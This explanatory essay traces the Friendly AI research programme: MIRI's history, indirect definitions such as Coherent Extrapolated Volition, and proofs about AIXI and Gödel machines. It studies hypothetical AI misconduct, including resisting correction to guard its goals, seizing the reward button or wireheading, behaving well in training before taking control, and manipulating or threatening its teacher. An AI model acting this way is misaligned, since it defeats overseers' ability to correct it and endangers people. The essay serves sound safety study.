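# Friendly AI as a Research Programme: Defining Friendliness Indirectly, and What Formal Proof Can and Cannot Promise

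## What Friendly AI set out to do

Friendly AI means an artificial intelligence that is far more capable than people and whose effects are reliably good for them. The term also refers to the research programme that tried to work out how to design one. It comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American AI theorist. His *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (2001) applied it to any AI advanced enough to make real-world plans in pursuit of goals. Such a system should benefit people and not harm them. Most researchers now call the problem of designing one AI alignment.

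Yudkowsky used "friendly" to mean outward behaviour that a person would roughly call friendly, not a copy of the human instinct for friendship. He left open what inner design might produce that behaviour. He said designers could not rely on limiting the AI's intelligence or giving it false beliefs, because he expected such measures to work for a while and then fail completely as the AI improved. He also thought it prudent to assume that nobody could restrain the AI by force. Safety therefore had to come from the AI's own goals.

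### Why benevolence would not come by itself

A superintelligence is an AI that far outperforms the best human minds at nearly every mental task. In chess, a program on a phone now beats any grandmaster, and the grandmaster can be confident of losing without knowing which move will lose the game. A superintelligence would have that kind of lead in engineering, persuasion and long-range planning as well.

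Yudkowsky founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), with Brian and Sabine Atkins in 2000 to bring about superintelligence as fast as possible. According to MIRI's *Mission and Strategy Update* (2024), the founders assumed that greater-than-human intelligence entails greater-than-human morality. When Yudkowsky examined this assumption properly, he decided it was completely wrong, and around 2003 the institute turned to the problem of making superintelligent AI safe.

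A car's route planner illustrates the mistake. The planner's goal can be written as a utility function, a rule that gives every outcome a number, with higher numbers for the outcomes the system is built to bring about. Here, a route might score higher the fewer minutes it takes to reach the address on the screen. Optimisation power is how effectively a system steers the world towards outcomes that its utility function ranks high. A planner with live traffic data has more of it than one with a ten-year-old map. Direction is which outcomes the utility function ranks high, and so what the optimisation power is used for. If the driver has typed in the wrong Newport, a better planner gets the car to the wrong town sooner, because better route-finding doesn't correct the address.

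A route planner's mistake wastes an afternoon. Yudkowsky discussed a much worse case, in which someone asks an AI to solve the Riemann hypothesis, an open problem about prime numbers, and the AI converts the whole Solar System into computing hardware to work on it. The AI has no malice, but it wipes out humanity because people live on the material it uses.

Steve Omohundro (2008), an American computer scientist, argued that this pattern is general. He reasoned that self-improving systems would come to approximate rational economic behaviour, and that almost all of them would therefore tend to protect themselves from harm, acquire resources and guard their utility functions against change. Yudkowsky illustrated the last tendency with a pill that would make him enjoy committing murder. He would refuse to take it because he would judge it by his current preferences, which include that people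 not die.

Under Omohundro's argument, an AI would have a reason to keep the goal it started with, whether that goal was good or bad. He allowed for exceptional systems that would change their own utility functions, and his reasoning applies only as far as a real AI behaves like a rational maximiser, which critics of the programme doubted it would. But the argument was enough to refute the idea that an intelligent AI would automatically be kind, so somebody would have to give it the right goal, and it would have to keep that goal.

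### Why self-improvement made proof attractive

Staying friendly is the harder requirement if the AI keeps changing. In recursive self-improvement, an AI repeatedly rewrites itself or builds successors to become more capable, much as a machinist can use a lathe to cut the parts for a more accurate lathe. Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues recount in *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence* that the British mathematician I. J. Good proposed in 1965 that machines would one day be smart enough to improve themselves this way and would quickly leave human intelligence far behind, which he called the intelligence explosion. Working examples now exist on a small scale. Sakana AI's *The Darwin Gödel Machine* presents a coding agent that rewrites its own code to do better at programming tasks. It has added, among other things, better editing tools and a record of which changes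 it tried before and why they failed.

Now suppose that each rewrite carries a small risk of corrupting the goal. Call the risk *p*. If the risks are independent, the chance that the goal is still intact after *n* rewrites is

(1 − *p*)ⁿ.

If each rewrite has a probability *p* of 0.1% of corrupting the goal, a respectable error rate for most human work, the goal has about a 90% chance of being intact after 100 rewrites. After 1,000 rewrites the chance is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37%, and after 10,000 it is roughly one in 22,000. Yudkowsky's own example involved a billion modifications, which would make failure virtually certain at any ordinary error rate.

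The calculation assumes that each rewrite carries an independent 0.1% risk and that a corrupted goal is never corrected later. Neither assumption has to be true. If the only risk were a 0.1% chance that the program checking every rewrite has a fatal bug, the chance of survival would stay at 99.9% however long the chain grew. The AI might also get more careful as it got more capable. When Yudkowsky made the argument online, a reader pointed out that if the risk was 1% at the first step, 0.1% at the second, 0.01% at the third and so on, the total would never pass about 1.1%.

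The assumption that nothing repairs the goal is easier to defend, at least as far as repair by the AI itself is concerned. If Omohundro is right, an AI whose goal had changed would tend to protect the new goal. Repair from outside would depend on people noticing in time and still being able to intervene, and Yudkowsky did not want to count on that. So the 37% figure is best read as a warning about what happens when a process of this kind has a constant error rate, not as a forecast for any actual system.

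The hope behind Friendly AI was to keep the risk from accumulating by making the goal an invariant of self-modification. In mathematics, an invariant is a property that stays true through every step of a process. For example, if someone moves money between two of their own accounts without fees, the total is an invariant. They can know it is unchanged after a thousand transfers without checking each one, because every transfer takes from one account exactly what it adds to the other.

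Proving that a system has a required property starts with a specification, which is a formal statement of that property. For a lift, it might be that the doors never open while the car is moving. Formal verification is a mathematical proof that a model of the system satisfies its specification. Testing the lift a thousand times covers only the sequences of button presses that were tried, whereas a proof covers every possible sequence, including those no tester would think of. The person who wants this assurance need not find the proof themselves. *Provably Safe AI*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, describes a scheme in which a human writes the specification, an AI produces both the program and the proof, and the human needs only a small, simple program to check the proof.

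Yudkowsky (2006), in a draft chapter on AI and global risk, used chip design as a model for self-modifying AI. Chip designers cannot patch a processor after it leaves the factory, and an arithmetic fault in the Pentium once cost Intel $475 million. He wrote that a formal proof of ten billion steps is as reliable as a proof of ten steps, but people cannot be trusted to check ten billion steps. The theorem-proving software of the day could not design and verify a whole chip unaided, so engineers had to combine human insight with machine checking. He thought a true AI might have both abilities and could use them on its own code to remain "knowably stable in its goals" through a great many changes.

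Testing looks weak by comparison. For an AI to have a 99% chance of keeping its goal intact through 1,000 independent rewrites, the risk at each rewrite must be no more than about one in 100,000. Showing this by testing, at the usual 95% confidence, takes about 300,000 trials without a failure. For a billion rewrites, it takes about 300 billion. In *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)*, Yudkowsky (2013) therefore held that statistical testing is unsuitable for changes that could cause a catastrophe, such as changes to the code that represents or interprets the AI's goals.

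Yudkowsky said the aim of proof was not a feeling of absolute safety. Proofs are only as strong as their axioms, the statements they start from, but if those are true, each further proof in a chain adds no significant risk. In terms of the formula above, proof would replace (1 − *p*)ⁿ with something like (1 − *q*), where *q* is the chance that the axioms or the specification were wrong, so the number of rewrites no longer matters. But *q* may still be large, and further proofs from the same axioms do not make it smaller. He also limited the claim to certain kinds of self-modification at certain stages of development, and he relied on the fact that an AI would at first be rewriting itself inside a computer chip, where events are highly predictable, more so than in the outside world.

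### From the Singularity Institute to MIRI

For its first decade or so, the programme produced more philosophy than mathematics. *Creating Friendly AI* appeared in June 2001. A few years later Yudkowsky proposed Coherent Extrapolated Volition, roughly the idea that a Friendly AI should act on what humanity would want if people knew more and thought faster. From about 2006 to 2012, the institute put most of its effort into building communities concerned with clear reasoning and risks to human survival. It became MIRI in January 2013, after selling its old name.

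The technical work picked up at the same time. Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff had been trying to describe, in formal logic, an agent that approves building successors much like itself. They developed the idea with Mihály Bárász and Paul Christiano at a workshop in November 2012 and refined it at another in April 2013. They ran into Löb's theorem, which limits a formal system's ability to prove that its own proofs are sound. The draft Yudkowsky released in 2013 only partly avoided this problem and did not settle how an agent that reasons with probabilities should judge changes to itself.

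Yudkowsky conceded that the model was very far from how a realistic AI would work, but defended it by analogy with chess. He argued that knowing how to play perfectly with unlimited computing power is not enough to build a working chess program, but a person who cannot explain even that is confused about the game and has no hope of building one. One reader objected that there were so many possible AI designs that work on any single model was very unlikely to be relevant, and that it might be better to wait until it was clearer what real AI would look like. Yudkowsky replied that an exact model, even a wrong one, lets people state exactly what it cannot do. This is a good defence of the mathematics as a way to learn, but it does not settle whether people would learn the lessons in time or whether those lessons would apply to machines of a different kind.

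From 2013 MIRI concentrated on this line of work, which it called Agent Foundations. In 2017 it shifted its main effort to new research directions that relied more on engineering. In December 2020 Nate Soares, then a senior figure at MIRI, wrote that this newer push had "largely failed", meaning that he and Yudkowsky no longer had enough hope in it to make it their main work. MIRI continued to support Agent Foundations on a smaller scale, without trying to enlarge the team.

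The larger change came in 2023. As late as that November, Bourgon's *Written statement* (2023) to a US Senate forum on AI described MIRI as an organisation that studies the technical challenges of making smarter-than-human AI safe. Malo Bourgon had recently become its chief executive, and in January 2024 he announced that policy and public communication would probably take priority over research. MIRI gave two main reasons. It had become less hopeful that anyone would find a technical solution in time, partly because GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 were more impressive than some of its staff had expected. The public and policymakers had also taken warnings of human extinction more seriously than it had expected. MIRI's *April 2024 Newsletter* (2024) reported that the institute had grown more pessimistic about solving alignment in time and relatively more hopeful about an agreement between governments to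 halt frontier AI for a very long time.

In *MIRI 2024 Communications Strategy*, Duleba (2024) stated the new aim as convincing the major powers to shut down frontier AI development worldwide. In its December update, MIRI (2024) said that alignment research, both its own and the wider field's, had gone "far too slowly to prevent disaster", and that it now thought an extinction-level catastrophe extremely likely without an international effort to suspend frontier research.

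Lisa Thiergart, a member of MIRI's staff, disagreed in a footnote to the January announcement. She wrote that research was MIRI's greater advantage in the medium and long term, and that it should do more technical work that regulators could use. A reader also objected, estimating that only ten or twenty people had ever developed an original approach to alignment, many of them with similar assumptions. The reader thought this was poor evidence that the problem was hopeless. The reader has a point about the size of the sample, but MIRI's case mainly compared how fast AI and the theory were advancing. One can accept that comparison without believing that a Friendly AI is impossible to build.

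MIRI has kept to its new course since then. In 2025 its technical governance team, which studies how governments could control AI development, published a research agenda that the EA Forum's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute* page lists as *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*. That September Yudkowsky and Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book that argues for the claim in its title. By May 2026 the podcast Clearer Thinking had posted an interview with Bourgon, and its notes list the topics as chip tracking, limits on training, inspections and a possible agreement between the United States and China. The institute still says that it would be an enormous tragedy if humanity never built a superintelligence. But it wants development to stop until people understand far better what they are doing, and Yudkowsky and Soares both think that people should first find ways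 to make themselves smarter and leave alignment to those smarter successors.

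## Defining friendliness by what must follow from it

In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky (2004) gave several reasons not to define an AI's goal by listing the things people value. One is that the list may be incomplete. If human psychology contained 245 separate drives and a programmer copied rough versions of ten into an AI, the AI would pursue those ten with total disregard for the other 235. It might keep everyone from harm by taking away their liberty if liberty wasn't on the list.

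A list of ten rules would probably go wrong. A rule such as "make people happy" seems clear to people because they interpret it with human emotions, but an AI would have only the words. Yudkowsky thought an AI trained to make people smile might fill the Solar System with tiny smiley faces. A list also makes no allowance for its authors being wrong about morality. He noted that people who were not very old could remember black Americans riding at the back of the bus, and he suspected that later generations would find some of today's ordinary customs just as shocking.

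He proposed instead to define friendliness indirectly, by specifying something from which good outcomes ought to follow. In 2001 he specified a way for the AI to hold its goal, in 2004 a procedure for finding out what people would want, and in 2005 a property that someone could prove the AI would keep.

### A goal the AI can be wrong about

As Omohundro's argument implies, an AI that is certain of its goals has a reason to resist correction. If it has three goals and a programmer decides the third was a mistake and tries to delete it, the AI will expect to achieve more of its current goals by refusing.

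In the 2001 design, Yudkowsky wanted the AI to treat its stated goals as fallible evidence of the intended ones. He called this external reference semantics. "Friendliness" would refer to something outside the AI, as "sky" refers to the actual sky. The AI could rewrite its description of friendliness without changing what friendliness is, just as editing its concept of the sky to make it green would leave the sky blue.

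He compared this with two worse ways of representing a goal. If the AI aims to satisfy whatever is stored under the label "Friendliness", it can succeed by replacing the contents with something easier to satisfy. If it aims at the description its programmers first wrote, it has no reason to replace that description, but it will resist their corrections. With external reference semantics, it aims at the thing the description approximates, so it has a reason to accept corrections and no reason to tamper with the description.

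If a plan has a 90% chance of fitting the AI's description of friendliness, and the description has a 90% chance of being right, the AI gives the plan an 81% chance of being friendly. Doubt about the description usually affects every option equally, so it doesn't change which one the AI chooses. It does matter when one option would cut the AI off from its programmers, because the AI would then lose its chance to discover errors in the description.

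The programmers' statements therefore count as evidence. In one of Yudkowsky's examples, the AI thinks an action is 90% likely to be friendly. It expects the programmers to object to nine out of ten unfriendly actions and to one friendly action in 10,000. If they object, the probability that the action is unfriendly rises from 10% to 99.9%. If they say nothing, the probability that it is friendly rises from 90% to about 95%, since they would be more likely to object to an unfriendly action.

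But the AI's belief that the programmers are reliable comes from the programmers. Yudkowsky accepted that this was circular and did not consider it a fatal flaw, though it does limit how far the AI can trust them. If the AI starts with a 5% suspicion that they are dishonest, reading "you can trust us" leaves that suspicion at 5%, because honest and dishonest programmers would both type it.

He also warned that an AI could have numbers labelled as probabilities and still pursue whatever events raised those numbers. In one of his imaginary dialogues, an AI concludes that its real goal is to maximise its programmer's satisfaction with its goals, and it offers to rewire the programmer's brain.

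External reference semantics specifies how the AI should hold its goal, but not what the goal refers to. In 2001, Yudkowsky proposed imagining all human minds laid on top of one another, using the traits that people share and leaving out each person's own beliefs. Selfish wishes would mostly cancel out, because each person's favour that person, while altruistic wishes would add up. At a minimum, the result had to settle questions on which people already agree. He guessed that at least 95% of people would call it unfriendly to exterminate humanity in order to solve the Riemann hypothesis. He only sketched how the AI would combine the minds.

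### Working out what people would want

Coherent Extrapolated Volition was a fuller answer. Yudkowsky explained it with the example of Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A because he thinks the diamond is inside. The diamond is actually in box B. Fred decides to take box A, but in a sense he wants box B, and Yudkowsky called this his volition. Working out Fred's volition means asking what he would choose if he knew where the diamond was.

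Yudkowsky extended the question to all of humanity and to changes other than supplying missing facts. He proposed that the AI act on what people would want "if we knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were", and had grown up further together. The wish to be a better person matters when someone's motives conflict. Suppose Fred decides to kill Steve and says he is protecting others, but he hates Steve and believes that hatred never justifies killing. If a Fred with less hatred would be horrified by the plan, killing Steve is not part of Fred's volition.

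Some of these predictions are less reliable than others. Yudkowsky used "spread" for how unpredictable a person's future wishes are, "muddle" for how far they contradict each other, as when someone wants a banana only until they get one, and "distance" for how hard it would be to explain the predicted wish to the person as they are now. He wanted the AI to need much stronger grounds for doing something than for preventing something. For example, if people's distant future selves would probably place a huge value on cheesecake, for reasons nobody today could understand, that might justify protecting cheesecakes but not filling everyone's life with them. If the predictions became too chaotic, the AI should stop and call a programmer, or shut down.

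"Coherent" meant that the AI would act only where people's extrapolated wishes agreed. The strength and clarity of a preference counted as well as the number of people who held it, so a strong, settled preference held by 10% of humanity might outweigh a weak, muddled one held by 60%. Two days after writing the essay, Yudkowsky decided that he had confused a way of choosing a future with a description of a pleasant place to live. He moved the rules for weighing agreement into the description, as rules that humanity might adopt later. He called the procedure itself an initial dynamic, a starting point that people's extrapolated wishes could replace with something else, including something that was not an AI.

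This replaced the question of what is good with the question of what people would want, which a sufficiently intelligent system might be able to answer as a matter of fact. It left open how to compute the answer. Yudkowsky admitted that different reasonable starting procedures might lead to different final procedures, and that predicting people in enough detail might create simulated people. He also considered appointing a "Last Judge", who could only approve or reject the predicted outcome.

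### An invariant that an AI can prove it keeps

Even a perfect description of what people would want is useless if the AI stops following it after rewriting itself a few times. In the 2004 essay, Yudkowsky called it relatively straightforward, in theory, to keep a well-specified invariant through self-modification. He thought the hard part was designing an invariant that would not lead the AI to wipe out humanity by accident. Later trouble with Löb's theorem showed that he was too optimistic about keeping the invariant.

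In *Technical definitions of FAI*, a mailing-list message, Yudkowsky (2005) tried to describe what a solution would look like. To be assured of friendliness, he wanted an accurate model of the AI that assigned nearly all its probability to friendly outcomes. His engineering example was K. Eric Drexler's design for a molecular logic unit, which had a calculated failure probability of 10⁻⁶⁴. He proposed to get this assurance by having the AI verify its own code. He therefore defined friendliness, in the technical sense, as an invariant that a recursively self-improving optimiser provably obeys.

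Taken literally, the definition would also include an AI that provably maximises paperclips for ever. Yudkowsky knew this, and gave the example of an AI that satisfies a theorem about maximising its reward by redefining "reward" as a counter inside itself. He therefore divided the work into four problems, and the definition covers only the first two.

1. Describe a class of invariants for which such a proof is possible at all. "This route is the shortest on the map" is a statement a route planner could prove, but "the driver will be glad she went" would need a formal theory of drivers.
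2. Given one of these invariants, design a self-improving optimiser that proves it follows it. The proof may rest on an assumption, such as the consistency of Peano arithmetic, the standard axioms for the whole numbers.
3. Find a formal, verifiable way to translate a human intention into an invariant. This depends on the first problem, because the class of provable invariants has to be rich enough to express whatever the translation produces.
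4. Intend something good. Solutions to the other three would carry out a bad intention just as faithfully.

Coherent Extrapolated Volition belongs mainly to the fourth problem. Yudkowsky used humanity's "collective volition" as his example of an intention to translate, and he was still working out how to translate it. Ordinary formal verification checks the code against the specification, but he also wanted to check the specification against what the programmers intended. The AI would treat the programmers as fallible causes of its design, examine the whole process that created it and report anything a human would call a mistake. Suppose a programmer writes "minimise reports of pain". An AI that knew why she wrote this should point out that she wanted patients to have less pain, and that silencing them would satisfy the specification without reducing their pain.

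He wanted the AI to check the checking procedure in the same way, to confirm that it also matched what people had meant by it. But he hoped for a probability of perhaps 90% that the invariant matched the intention, lower than the near-certainty he expected for transistors. That is a large concession, because even if the axioms were certain, *q*, the chance that the axioms or the specification are wrong, would be roughly 10%.

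The 2005 definition requires something that never changes, while the 2001 design requires goals that programmers can correct. An AI could meet both of these seemingly conflicting requirements if its aim of finding and following what its makers meant never changes, but it can improve its description of what they meant. Yudkowsky had already said much the same in 2004, when he recalled looking for a correctable utility function whose method of correction would survive self-modification.

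### Several meanings under one name

By 2012 people were using "Friendly AI" for several of these ideas. The writer Chris Hallquist (2012), in *Work harder on tabooing "Friendly AI"*, asked them to say what they meant without the term. The Singularity Institute's website defined it as an AI whose actions are, on the whole, beneficial to humanity. Yudkowsky had used it for an AI created with specified motivations. Stuart Armstrong, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom had written about AI systems designed to be low-risk, and Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon had written about an AI with a stable, desirable utility function. Hallquist thought people might also mean an AI with a proof of its friendliness, or one whose motivations were an ideal extrapolation of human values.

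Imagine a company builds a superintelligence from a flawed estimate of what people would want, which gives too little weight to privacy. The system cures most diseases and prevents several wars, but it also reads everyone's letters. It is Friendly by the website's definition, because its effects are good on the whole. But nobody has proved anything about it, and its motivations are not an ideal extrapolation of anyone's values. Whether it was low-risk by design depends on whether the company had good reason to expect this result or was just lucky.

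These differences matter because almost everybody wants AI to be beneficial, and it is easy to treat that agreement as support for one particular way of getting there. Hallquist found an example in the paper by Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom, which argued that if people could design a friendly oracle, an AI that only answers questions, they could probably design a Friendly AI without that restriction. If "friendly" means low-risk, this doesn't follow, since the oracle might be low-risk only because it is restricted to answering questions. The argument works only if "friendly" means that the AI has a safe utility function. In the comments, someone writing as one of the paper's authors apologised for being unclear and said that they had meant AI based on a utility function.

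### Whether anyone could check the answer

The broadest definition, "whatever leads to good outcomes", is the easiest to accuse of being empty. One reader of Hallquist's post said the term existed to get people to agree that Friendly AI was good before they knew what it meant. Even if that accusation about motives is wrong, an engineer can't use the definition to decide what to build, and a tester can't use it to decide what to test.

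Another reader replied by comparing Friendly AI to quicksort, a fast method for sorting a list. Knowing exactly what quicksort is requires knowing its steps, the reader argued, so anyone who knew exactly what Friendly AI was would already have the source code. Other readers answered that this confused an algorithm with what people want from it. Their argument was stronger, because people can know that they want a sorted list, and recognise one when they see it, without knowing how to sort.

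This defends the idea of defining friendliness by its results, but nobody has a test for a good future like the one for a sorted list. Anyone can check that a list has the same items as before and that they are in order. Even a clear requirement might be impossible to meet, and Muehlhauser replied to Hallquist that this could happen to Friendly AI. It may be that only a superintelligence that followed something like Coherent Extrapolated Volition would be beneficial, and that nobody would ever make sense of combining and extrapolating human values.

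Yudkowsky (2003) had already argued in *Re: SIAI's flawed friendliness analysis* that a working theory would have to refer only to things that physically exist, information that reaches the AI's senses, and computations the AI knows how to perform. None of his definitions met his own standard. Coherent Extrapolated Volition at least refers to actual people, but nobody has defined "knew more" or "the people we wished we were" precisely enough to compute.

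Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, an encyclopaedia entry whose editors include Yudkowsky, gives an example of a partial test. If a version of the procedure finds no consistent human wish to avoid being eaten by a paperclip-maximising AI, the designers should suspect the procedure. But the entry also warns them against trying a dozen versions until one passes, because the version that passed would probably be the first whose remaining flaws were hidden. The indirect definition rules out some AIs, but nobody can yet use it to approve one.

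### Who decides

Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin, thought Yudkowsky had left out politics. In a critique of *Creating Friendly AI* that Yudkowsky answered point by point in May 2003, Hibbard argued that corporations and governments would own the most powerful AIs and choose their values. Corporations would build them to seek profit, and governments to seek political and military power. He believed that only a strong public movement could force these organisations to protect everyone's interests, through regulation and an agency to monitor AI development.

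He also complained that the design left terms such as "good", "valid" and "mistaken" undefined, so a wealthy organisation could define them to suit itself. Only a superintelligence could know people well enough to apply the 2001 definition of friendliness, and until one existed, the programmers would decide what the AI learned.

Yudkowsky replied that there was nothing to fight over, because anyone who could give an AI a chosen set of values could also give it values that fairly represented humanity, and anyone without that skill would destroy the world whatever they intended. He said people fighting over the AI's values were "fighting over who gets to commit suicide". He did not think a government could force someone to build a Friendly AI against their will, or that officials could look at a design and tell whether it was safe. He accepted that his theory was incomplete. He said a young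 AI should stay out of the real world, and if it had to act, it might as well do what the programmer told it.

This answers Hibbard only if the people able to build such an AI are also willing to share control of it. Yudkowsky expected them to be, because they would understand the Prisoner's Dilemma, a puzzle in which two people both do better by cooperating than by betraying each other. But people who understand the dilemma may still not want to cooperate, especially if they expect to win outright. Telling a young AI to obey its programmer also gives the programmer the power that worried Hibbard. MIRI has since moved much closer to Hibbard on regulation, although the international agreement it now wants is meant to halt frontier development, not to choose an AI's values.

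Yudkowsky took the question of fairness more seriously in the 2004 essay. He said that programmers were ordinary people who deserved no bigger vote than anyone else. He also refused to write a bill of rights into the initial procedure, because he expected to get at least three out of ten rights wrong. One questioner worried that without one, a selfish 80% of humanity might vote to disenfranchise the other 20%. Yudkowsky agreed that this was a real possibility. He still preferred a collective procedure to one that granted each person their own wishes, because humanity could later move from the first to the second but not back.

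Someone still has to decide whose wishes count, and how much. Arbital recommends including every living person, because this boundary is simple and those people can choose to protect animals or future generations if they care about them. A commenter on the entry listed other options, including counting everyone who has ever lived or weighting people by their current influence. The commenter also noted that equal votes would take influence away from researchers, investors and regulators. That seems to work against the aim of preventing a fight over AI, since these are the people best placed to start one.

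The method of combining wishes can matter just as much. In 2023 Yudkowsky added to the entry a problem that Thomas Cederborg had found in one version of a proposal by Bostrom, in which representatives of different views bargain over the outcome. If they fail to agree, a randomly chosen person becomes dictator. Suppose 1% of people truly want to create a hell for everyone else, and that this hell would be 100 times as bad as a heaven would be good. With heaven worth 1 and an empty universe worth 0, everyone else values the lottery at

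0.99 × 1 − 0.01 × 100 = −0.01.

They would be better off with nothing, so the 1% could demand the whole future in return for not creating hell. Yudkowsky agreed that this ruled out the lottery as a starting point. He added that anyone who might miss such a problem, possibly including himself, was not reliably smart enough to implement Coherent Extrapolated Volition.

The entry's protection against a selfish majority gives extra power to the project's contributors. The AI would work out what they would want and use that to accept or reject humanity's plan as a whole. After a rejection, it would leave out the parts of people's extrapolated wishes that involve ignoring everyone else if they had the power to do so, and try again. If the new plan were also rejected, the AI would shut down. There may be good reasons for this veto, but it is a political arrangement, and Hibbard was right that somebody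 would have to choose it.

### Not for the first AI

Yudkowsky wrote in 2004 that he might scrap Coherent Extrapolated Volition within a year. He kept it, but no longer as a goal for the first superintelligence. Arbital recommends it only to people who are extremely confident that they can align an AI on a complicated target. The first advanced AI should instead do limited tasks that its operators set. Extrapolating volition would require the AI to act on its own without a fixed end point, and to interpret phrases such as "know more" that already involve value judgements. The designers might first have to build an AI that could learn what people mean, and then ask it to carry out the procedure.

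On this view, the idea is still useful because rivals could agree on it in advance for a second AI. The entry compares them to two scientists who disagree about the mass of the electron but agree on an experiment to settle it. It is easier to agree before anyone knows the answer.

MIRI's *Aligned to whom?*, an online supplement to Yudkowsky and Soares's 2025 book, still includes the coherent extrapolated volition of all humankind among the proposals that try to be fair to everyone without encouraging a race for superintelligence. It also says that people could argue endlessly about the principles and trade-offs. Its firmest advice to anyone discussing how humanity should someday use superintelligence is to avoid proposals that would encourage others to race for it or break an international agreement.

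## A guarantee of power is not a guarantee of direction

Before switching on a superintelligence with a given utility function, engineers might try to prove any of three theorems about it. A power theorem would show that the AI is good at bringing about outcomes that score highly on that function. A stability theorem would show that the AI keeps the same utility function however often it rewrites itself. A direction theorem would show that the high-scoring outcomes are good for people.

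A system can be powerful and stable and still have the wrong goal. A programmer could prove that a route planner always finds the fastest route on its map, and that no software update will ever change the address on the screen. Both proofs would still be correct if the driver had chosen the wrong town named Newport.

In 2005, Yudkowsky defined friendliness as a provable invariant. This definition requires a stability theorem, and he left the question of direction to later problems on his list. He illustrated the gap with AIXI, a mathematical model of a perfectly capable agent.

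### AIXI and the reward channel

Marcus Hutter, a computer scientist, introduced AIXI in 2000. In each cycle, AIXI takes an action, then receives an observation, such as a camera image, and a numerical reward. In chess, it might get +1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 the rest of the time. It acts to maximise the sum of its future rewards.

AIXI starts with no knowledge of its surroundings. It considers every computer program that could be producing its observations and rewards, and discards each one that makes a wrong prediction. A program ℓ bits long gets a weight of 2^(−ℓ), so a 10-bit explanation counts 1,024 times as much as a 20-bit one. Leaving aside how AIXI adapts its later actions to what it observes, it gives a sequence of actions the value

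Σ 2^(−ℓ(*h*)) × (*r*ₖ + … + *r*ₘ).

The sum covers every program *h* that fits the history so far, and *r*ₖ to *r*ₘ are the rewards that *h* predicts from the current cycle to the last one. AIXI takes the actions with the highest value.

No computer can calculate this sum exactly, but people can prove theorems about an agent that does. Hutter (2003), in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, argued that AIXI is the most intelligent unbiased agent possible. One result behind this claim is a power theorem, which shows that no other agent does at least as well as AIXI, measured by reward, in every environment and better in at least one.

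Hutter expected people to supply the reward. He wrote that humans would eventually be the environment the agent communicates with, and that "we want to dictate what is good and what is wrong". But AIXI gets only a number from them, and its goal does not depend on why they sent it.

Yudkowsky imagined a version of AIXI that could exist as a physical machine, improve itself and provably keep the invariant "maximise the reward channel". People would reward it by pressing a big green button. He described two ways this could go wrong. One is the redefined reward counter mentioned earlier. The other is that an AI working exactly as Hutter specified would reshape everything it could ever reach to make the channel as likely as possible to stay at its maximum. If clearing a city made the button safer by one part in a million, it would clear the city, because the people living there aren't part of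 the sum it maximises.

Hutter's original AIXI could not tamper with an internal counter, because in his model the agent and its environment are separate computers that cannot read each other's working memory. But the button people press to reward the agent is part of the environment, so the agent can act to seize it. *Embedded Agency* (2019) points out that controlling the button earns more reward than working out what the people pressing it want. Such an agent might behave well during training and plan to take the button afterwards.

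Mark Ring and Laurent Orseau made a similar argument about a "delusion box", a device an agent can use to alter its own observations. A reward-seeking agent will use the box because it gives a constant reward of 1, while the agent expects less than 1 on average without it. *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) notes that their arguments look formal but fall short of complete proofs. *AIXIjs* (2017) demonstrates the idea in a small grid, where one tile lets the agent replace all its rewards with a number of about 10¹⁶, far more than it could earn by following the rules.

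Hutter was less worried at first. In *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Hutter (2012) imagined a robot controlled by AIXI and asked whether it would hack its own reward, as people do with drugs. He answered "likely no", because the robot would die and so earn little reward in the long run. The risk of death is a good reason not to do this carelessly, but it is also a reason for the robot to secure its power supply first and keep people away from it. He also noted that the robot might get more reward by manipulating or threatening its teacher, and left open whether pure reward maximisers would be friendly or psychopathic.

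Four years later he took a firmer view. In *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning*, Everitt and Hutter (2016) wrote that learning from reward does not work well for generally intelligent agents, because they have an incentive to tamper with the reward sensor. They proposed an agent that treats the reward as evidence about a utility function, much as the AI in Yudkowsky's 2001 design treats its stated goals as evidence. A constraint on the agent's actions removes the incentive to tamper. This would stop the agent from seizing the reward button, but it could still infer the wrong utility function from how people press it.

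### The Gödel machine

AIXI's rule for choosing actions is fixed. Jürgen Schmidhuber designed a machine that can rewrite all of its own software, but only after proving that the rewrite is worthwhile. *Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003) describes it roughly as follows.

1. The machine starts with a program for doing its job, which may be a poor one, and a second program that searches for proofs. Its axioms describe the hardware, the initial software, whatever people know about the environment, and a utility function.
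2. The proof searcher generates pairs, each made up of a possible replacement program and a proof about it.
3. It stops when it finds a proof that switching to the replacement at a certain time *t* is better than not switching:

   *u*(switch at *t*) > *u*(do not switch at *t*).

4. The machine checks that time *t* has not already passed, waits for it, and runs the replacement. The replacement may overwrite anything in the software, including the proof searcher.

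"Do not switch" means continuing to search, so its value includes any better rewrite the machine might find later. Suppose a rewrite would raise the machine's expected utility from 100 to 110. If more searching would lead to a rewrite worth 130, but the lost time would reduce utility by 5, then continuing to search is worth 125. The rewrite worth 110 therefore fails the condition, and the machine keeps searching.

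Schmidhuber's optimality theorem applies to any formally specified utility function, assuming the axioms are consistent. Once the machine has proved a rewrite useful, making it is better than waiting for the searcher to find another, and Schmidhuber calls such a rewrite globally optimal. The machine has to ignore improvements it cannot prove useful, however good they are. He acknowledged that for some environments and utility functions it could never prove any rewrite useful.

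The theorem combines power with a kind of stability, because a proof that a rewrite is useful must account for the later rewrites it leads to. The machine can even change its utility function, but only if the new one is provably better according to the old one. Whether an agent can trust a successor's proofs in this way is a difficult problem in logic. Even if it can, the theorem guarantees nothing about direction, because it holds for any utility function, including a terrible one.

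Some of Schmidhuber's own examples show this. In certain environments, he wrote, a machine gets the most reward by repeating one pleasurable action forever, as fast as possible. A globally optimal rewrite might then delete most of the machine's software, including the proof searcher. In another example, a machine with a 100-year lifetime proves that it should spend ten years building faster hardware out of the physical resources around it. The proof would still be valid if people were using those resources, unless the utility function counted the loss to them.

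### Steadfast and friendly

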